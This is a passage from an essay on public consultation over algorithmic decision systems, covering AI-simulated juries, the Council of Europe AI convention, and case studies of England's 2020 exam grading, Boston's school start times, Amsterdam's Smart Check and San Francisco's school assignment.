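where *c* is the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and *p* is the correlation between their rankings of the policies. For a larger group, the gap between *c* and *p* is averaged over every pair.

Suppose two jurors rate the considerations about fraud almost identically (*c* = 0.8) but rank the policies differently (*p* = −0.1). Their score is −0.8. After discussion, they realise they care about different things, so *c* falls to 0.1 while *p* stays the same, and their score rises to 0.6. They agree less about the considerations than before, but each can now see why the other prefers a different policy.

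The AI agents argued as politely and carefully as people do, but their scores on this measure improved only slightly, and mostly on questions with less ethical conflict. Their initial views were about a third as diverse as those in human assemblies. The agents' views moved further apart during deliberation, whereas people's views usually move closer together. Giving the agents different personas did not make them behave like human groups. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) supports the finding on diversity. It found that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied far more than the answers of 21 language models.

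This is good evidence against replacing jurors with language models. Flechtner also criticises the Habermas Machine, but the evidence against it is weaker because real people supply the opinions and can reject the result. Flechtner accepts that language models can be useful tools if people keep the authority to judge. A model could summarise thousands of public comments for a jury on fraud software, provided jurors could also read the originals.

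### The Council of Europe's convention

Few laws require governments to discuss AI with the public. The main international example is Article 19 of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), countries that join must encourage informed public debate and consult a range of interested groups about how to use AI. The convention applies to public authorities and to private organisations acting for them, so a welfare office could not avoid it by hiring a contractor to run its fraud-detection software.

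The duty is too general to guarantee a jury on that software, because a government could hold a national debate about AI without mentioning the welfare office. But campaigners could cite the article when they ask why nobody consulted the public about a system with serious effects.

The Council of Europe's AI convention may not take effect for some time. Eunews explains that it takes effect just over three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, but in June the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council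 of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still gave no date on which it would take effect for the EU.

### Representatives of the people a system judges

Engineers may keep adjusting a system for years after a jury's week of deliberation ends. *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems*, by Anna Lenhart (Federation of American Scientists, June 2026), proposes a more lasting arrangement. The US government would recruit people whom AI systems make decisions about, such as job applicants or defendants, and involve them in overseeing those systems.

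The model for this is a programme at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. During the AIDS epidemic, patients demanded that officials consider their experience when judging new drugs. The FDA now recruits and trains patients to take part in decisions about medicines, including what a clinical trial should measure. Choosing what to measure is much like choosing a target variable. A cancer trial can measure how long patients live or how far their tumours shrink, just as fraud software can predict deliberate fraud or any overpayment.

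Lenhart suggests trying the idea first at the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, and at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards. Congress could also provide for representatives in new laws on AI. Procurement looks especially promising because a buyer can demand a different target or a published threshold before signing the contract but may have no right to either afterwards.

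Lenhart warns of "participation washing", in which an organisation involves people for show and gives them no influence. A public record of what the representatives asked for, what the agency changed and why it refused the rest would make this easier to detect. Representatives also need pay and accessible meetings, since the people most exposed to a welfare system are often those who find it hardest to give their time.

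Even with real influence, claimants' representatives would not speak for the taxpayers who fund the benefits or for people who have never claimed any, so they would be more like a stakeholder committee than a citizens' jury. The welfare office could use both. It could ask a jury how many wrongful investigations are acceptable, then have trained claimants check that later changes to the target or the penalty stay within that number.

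## Four public systems whose goals met public judgement

The welfare office and its jury were imaginary, but England's exams regulator, the city of Amsterdam and the school districts of Boston and San Francisco all asked people what they wanted from real decision systems. Each later dropped or decided to replace its system.

### England's exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the pandemic. The education secretary told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to arrange calculated grades instead and, as far as possible, to keep their distribution close to that of earlier years. Teachers would estimate each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. A statistical model would then correct for schools that were too generous or too strict.

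Ofqual's *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020) proposed five aims for the model. It should give students the grades they would most likely have achieved, apply one method to as many of them as possible, be easy to explain, protect groups from systematic disadvantage, and be practical for the exam boards. Ofqual asked for views between 15 and 29 April and received 12,623 responses. Ofqual's *Analysis of consultation responses* (2020) gives these results for the three questions that mattered most to the model:

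| Proposal | Agreed | Neither | Disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The five aims | 89% | 5% | 5% |
| Emphasise each school's past results | 54% | 13% | 33% |
| Ignore whether a school's results have been rising or falling | 45% | 29% | 27% |

The method had much less support than the aims. Respondents also predicted several of the problems that followed, raising concerns about small classes, schools that were improving quickly, and strong students at schools with weak results. Students in Year 11 or above made up most of those waiting for grades, but they sent fewer than 1,000 responses, while parents sent more than 4,000.

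Ofqual could not show respondents the model, because it had not chosen one yet. It did tell them that statistics would often overrule teachers, and that about a third of teachers' grades were likely to be too generous. But nobody saw how many grades the model would lower, what it would do with small classes, or how it would treat a particular student. Respondents could object to the use of statistics, but the minister had already decided to have the grades standardised. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, Ofqual and its counterparts in the rest of the UK published the full details only on results day. They were short of time, did not want to make students anxious, and feared that schools would change their estimates if they knew the method.

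Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the model Ofqual chose. For each school and subject, the model predicted how many students would get each grade, using the school's past results and adjusting for how well that year's students had done in earlier exams. Students then received those grades in the order their teachers had ranked them.

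Suppose a teacher gives a class of 20 students 5 As, 8 Bs, 6 Cs and a D, but the model predicts 2 As, 6 Bs, 8 Cs and 4 Ds. The top two students keep their As and the next three drop to a B. Those three take up half of the six Bs, so five other students drop from a B to a C, and three drop from a C to a D. Eleven of the 20 students get a lower grade than their teacher gave them, though nobody drops by more than one grade.

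Students received their results on 13 August for A levels, the exams that most English universities use to select students. Ofqual reported that 96.4% of grades were within one grade of the teacher's estimate. The Independent's *Ofqual suggests online exams could be option next summer* reports that the model had lowered nearly 40% of them. Both figures could be true because a grade one below the teacher's estimate still counted as within one grade. A drop of that size could still lose a student a university place that required an A.

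Classes with fewer than about 15 students were too small for reliable statistics, so the model relied more on their teachers' estimates, which were usually generous. Private schools have more small classes, so they benefited most. Ofqual knew about the problem but found no solution.

Students protested, and four days after the results came out the government announced that they would get the grades their teachers had given them. Those whose calculated grade was higher could keep it.

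Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, apologised to Parliament two weeks later. In his *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, he pointed out that 89% of respondents had supported the aims. At the hearing, transcribed in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020), he explained what had gone wrong. If 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A, in a normal year about 200 of them will have a bad day and get a B. The model had to choose those students in advance, and each of them could reasonably say that they were an A student.

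The example shows a conflict that the consultation question left out. An A is the most likely grade for each of the 1,000 students, so the first aim on its own would produce 1,000 As, but keeping results in line with earlier years allows only about 800. Ofqual had said it would pursue the five aims while maintaining standards over time, but that condition was not among the aims people rated. So someone could consistently support all five aims and still object when the model took away an A.

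Taylor told the committee that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable. The regulator had an interest in that conclusion because it built the algorithm, but there is some evidence for it. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used broadly similar models and also had to go back to the schools' grades. However, the four failures are not independent tests. Scotland reversed its decision before England's results came out, so students in England already knew that a government could be made to back down.

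### Boston's school start times

A team from MIT won a competition to improve Boston's school bus routes. Its routing software took 50 buses off the road and saved about $5 million a year, according to *Optimizing schools’ start time and bus routes*, a paper about the project. The district then used the team's software to choose new school start times, which had not changed for decades.

The schedule was meant to start high schools later, because research had found that teenagers do better with a later start. It was also meant to reduce the number of young children finishing after 4 p.m. and the amount the district spent on buses. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) adds that the model was meant to reduce the difference between white and minority students' start times.

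These objectives conflict because schools share buses. Suppose a district has 300 bus runs each morning. If its schools start at three times an hour apart, each bus can do three runs and the district needs 100 buses. If they all start at 8:15, it needs 300. A district that moves its high schools to a later start without buying buses usually has to move some younger children earlier.

Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation from three weeks before the vote, summarises the public feedback the district had received. In a survey, 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff rated possible start times from 1 (strongly dislike) to 7 (strongly like). Times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but there was no consensus. At one large elementary school, every start time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. The district also held 17 events, where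 people asked for high schools to start later and for fewer late finishes. The district said it had engaged about 20,000 people, but more than 10,000 of those were website views.

The School Committee approved the new schedule on 6 December 2017. According to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), 84% of the city's 125 public schools would get new start times. By two measures, the software had done what the district asked: the share of secondary students starting after 8 a.m. would rise from 27% to over 94%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4 p.m. would fall from 33% to 15%.

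Parents of younger children objected to the new times. One father said in WHDH's *Boston schools cancel new start times amid pushback* that his wife would struggle to go back to work if their daughter finished school at 2 p.m. Hundreds of parents came to a meeting the next week, where one said "Your algorithm does not value our kids", according to the Boston Herald's *School committee members call for board to ‘revisit’ bell times* (2017). On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, dropped the plan. In a letter published in WHDH's *Boston Public Schools announce they will not change school start times*, he wrote that the schedule would have met its academic goal but disrupted families more than the district had intended.

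People still disagree about what went wrong. A parent writing in the Dorchester Reporter's *The algorithm method is a problem* blamed a top-down process that largely ignored the survey, in which most parents had asked for start times between 8 and 9. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) calls the dispute a "fundamentally human conflict" that no amount of computing power could have solved. In *Don’t blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked* (2017), the parents' group QUEST asked why people were blaming algorithms for political decisions.

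The parent is right that the survey predicted the reaction, but following it would have been expensive. The start times most people wanted were close together, which requires the most buses. Asking parents which times they liked could not show how much money they would take from classrooms to avoid a 7:30 start. The district could have asked them that directly.

The dispute about equity is harder to settle. The model tried to equalise start times between white and minority students. Civil rights groups replied that the burden of the changes would fall mostly on families of colour. Start times could be equal and the burden still unequal, because a parent who can work from home will find an early finish much easier to manage than one who works fixed shifts. The objective included when children started school but not how a new time would affect their parents.

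### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built Smart Check to decide which applications for welfare benefits needed further investigation. Dutch authorities had already harmed innocent people with biased fraud-detection software, and the city was determined not to repeat this. It took much more care than some other public bodies. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says that Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its model flagged too many people from vulnerable groups, and that the French agency CNAF had never audited its model for bias.

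The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant and learned from past investigations. Its first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than those with it. The developers changed how much each past case counted in training until the two groups were about equally likely to be wrongly flagged. The City of Amsterdam said in the official register of Dutch algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it was better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate.

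The city also consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people who receive benefits. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) calls the council's input on the algorithm's design and use valuable, but the council opposed the project. Its members worried about what an algorithm could do to people already in a precarious position, and one of them later told reporters that they had distrusted it from the start. Both accounts could be true if the city welcomed the council's advice on how to build the system but not on whether to build it.

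Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights campaigner who was informally advising the city, had a similar reaction. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025) reports that he nearly fell off his chair in February 2023 when he learned that an algorithm would assess every application. According to the Pulitzer Center, Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought promising early results had vindicated the project.

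The city tried the model on real applications in 2023. The model was again biased, this time wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals too often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project that November.

A short pilot can't measure bias precisely. If a model wrongly flags 20% of honest applicants and a pilot includes 100 honest women, the measured rate for women could easily be anywhere from 12% to 28% by chance, so the new bias may have been partly random. Stopping was still reasonable, because the city had justified the model by saying it would be fairer and more effective than its staff, and the pilot supported neither claim.

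The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) asks whether a risk assessment algorithm can ever be fair. One failed pilot isn't enough to answer that question, and the council's objection would have applied even if the pilot had succeeded.

### San Francisco's school places

In 2011, San Francisco began using a new system that, like New York's, assigned pupils to schools from ranked lists. The designers wanted a procedure that was easy to explain and that satisfied families' preferences as far as the number of places allowed. They assumed that families could find out about the schools, get to the ones they preferred and trust the procedure enough to rank schools honestly.

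The district asked every family to rank the schools it wanted, but the rankings didn't show what families thought the system should be for. Parents couldn't use them to ask for mixed classrooms or a guaranteed place near home.

The San Francisco Public Press found that almost three-quarters of families got one of their choices, so many did fairly well by the system's own measure. But the district's first goal was classroom diversity, and the number of schools dominated by one race had risen significantly since the year before the system began. In six out of ten schools, a single racial group was in the majority. The system gave priority to children from areas with low test scores, but like New York's mixing rule, this could help only those who applied.

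Other families found the process baffling. A mother in KQED's *How the San Francisco School Lottery Works, And How It Doesn't* had read online advice on gaming the lottery, and listed 17 schools although she wanted only a handful. Her child got a school that was neither on the list nor in the neighbourhood. If the procedure worked as intended, listing extra schools could not have improved the child's chances at the ones the family wanted. It could only have got the child a place at one of the extra schools instead of one assigned by the district. The designers had tried to make such tactics pointless, but that is little help if parents don't know or believe it.

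In December 2018 the elected school board called for a new plan for elementary schools. The school district (SFUSD) says in *What's Happening With Student Assignment* that the old system had also made schools compete for pupils, because their budgets depended on enrolment. The new plan's goals were diversity, predictability and places close to home.

The board approved a design in December 2020. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing School Choice for Diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District*, families would choose only among the schools in their zone, some places would be reserved to keep schools mixed, and homeless and foster children would get priority. This makes diversity a constraint on the match instead of a hoped-for result of families' choices. The design also gives families fewer choices, and some could be worse off if their zone has few good schools.

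The district planned to start in the 2024–25 school year. By August 2023 it had moved the date to 2026, according to WiDS Worldwide's *Student Assignment Design and Public Sector Research Collaborations* (2023), a talk by the researchers who helped to design the policy. Even on that timetable, families would have used the old system for about eight years after the board resolved to replace it.

### What the consultations predicted

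| System | What people were asked | Who could stop it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| England's grades | Whether they agreed with the aims and the broad method | The government and Ofqual | Withdrawn four days after the results |
| Boston's start times | Which times they liked and what mattered to them | The school district | Dropped 16 days after the vote |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | How to design and use the model | The city government | Dropped after a pilot |
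| San Francisco's school places | Which schools they wanted | The elected school board | Replacement approved after nine years |

The 89% agreement with Ofqual's aims in England was a poor predictor of how people would react to their grades, but this doesn't show that people changed their minds. Most respondents were parents and teachers, and the students who protested may never have seen the consultation. Respondents who agreed with the list of aims weren't told how much of one aim Ofqual would give up for another. The weaker support for using schools' past results was a better predictor of the reaction, because that question was closer to what the model would do.

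Boston fits the same pattern. People at its meetings wanted high schools to start later and fewer schools to finish late. The schedule delivered both, but parents rejected it once they could look up their own child's school. The survey about particular times had been more informative than the list of priorities, even though it left out the cost. Amsterdam was different because the people consulted there were hostile from the beginning.

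There is little sign that consulting people early changed any of these goals. Ofqual kept its emphasis on past results and continued to ignore schools' trajectories. It changed its mind about giving grades to students in Year 10 and below after schools and parents complained, but this was before the formal consultation began, and it affected who got a grade, not how grades were decided. Boston's priorities closely match what people said at its events, but they also match the reasons the district first gave for acting, so the events may only have confirmed them. Amsterdam went ahead with its pilot over the council's opposition. San Francisco changed its goal, but only after families had lived with the results for years.

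None of the consultations gave people the power to reject the system. A respondent in England could tick "strongly disagree", but by then the minister had cancelled the exams. Ofqual had advised holding them with social distancing, and Taylor told Parliament that the minister decided otherwise without consulting it again. Amsterdam's council could only advise. Similarly, the American transplant board overruled a committee's preferred lung weights in 2025. People in England and Boston eventually stopped their systems by protesting.

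Protest is an unreliable substitute for a veto. Like consultation, it favours people with time to spare, and it works best when they have a clear loss to point to. Boston's parents could see their new start times at once. The teenagers who would have slept longer had less to say. After the reversal they kept their old timetables, and what Chang called the "institutional inequities" of the existing schedule remained.

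### What a fair test would need

These four cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often consultation fails. Public bodies also adopt systems that cause little dispute, but few journalists write about those. The Boston school district, for example, kept the bus routes that the same team had designed. The routes changed which bus a child took, while the new schedule would have changed when many parents could work. Darden Ideas to Action, a business school's magazine, describes how San Francisco later changed its school start times with help from one of Boston's designers. Someone who studied only Boston might conclude that parents will never accept an optimised schedule.

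The cases also can't show whether a different consultation would have saved any of the systems, because they differ in too many other ways. England's students were in the middle of a pandemic and had lost their chance to sit an exam. Amsterdam stopped its system because of test results rather than a public outcry. If Ofqual had shown people the likely results in June, it might have won them over or faced the same protests two months earlier.

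To find out, researchers would need many public bodies that plan to use similar software for a similar purpose, such as choosing school start times. They could randomly split these bodies into two groups. One group would ask residents only about the aims, and the other would also show them the projected results for their own families. Before starting, the researchers would have to decide how to measure acceptance and record each body's goal in enough detail to see whether the consultation changed it. They would also need to question the same residents again once the system was running. They could add a third group in which residents could reject the system.

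Suppose half the systems in such a trial survive their first year after a consultation on aims alone, and 80% survive when people have seen the results. Researchers would need about 40 cities in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a difference that large. Few countries have that many cities buying the same kind of software at the same time.

A smaller experiment could answer part of the question. A regulator could show half its respondents a list of aims and the other half the same list with an example of a student who loses a grade. If the example reduced support from 89% to 79%, about 210 people in each half would usually be enough to detect the drop. Ofqual received 10,905 answers to its question about the aims. It could not have known in April how many of the teachers' grades its model would lower, but it could have described a class of 20 students and asked people whether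 they would accept what happened to the eleven.
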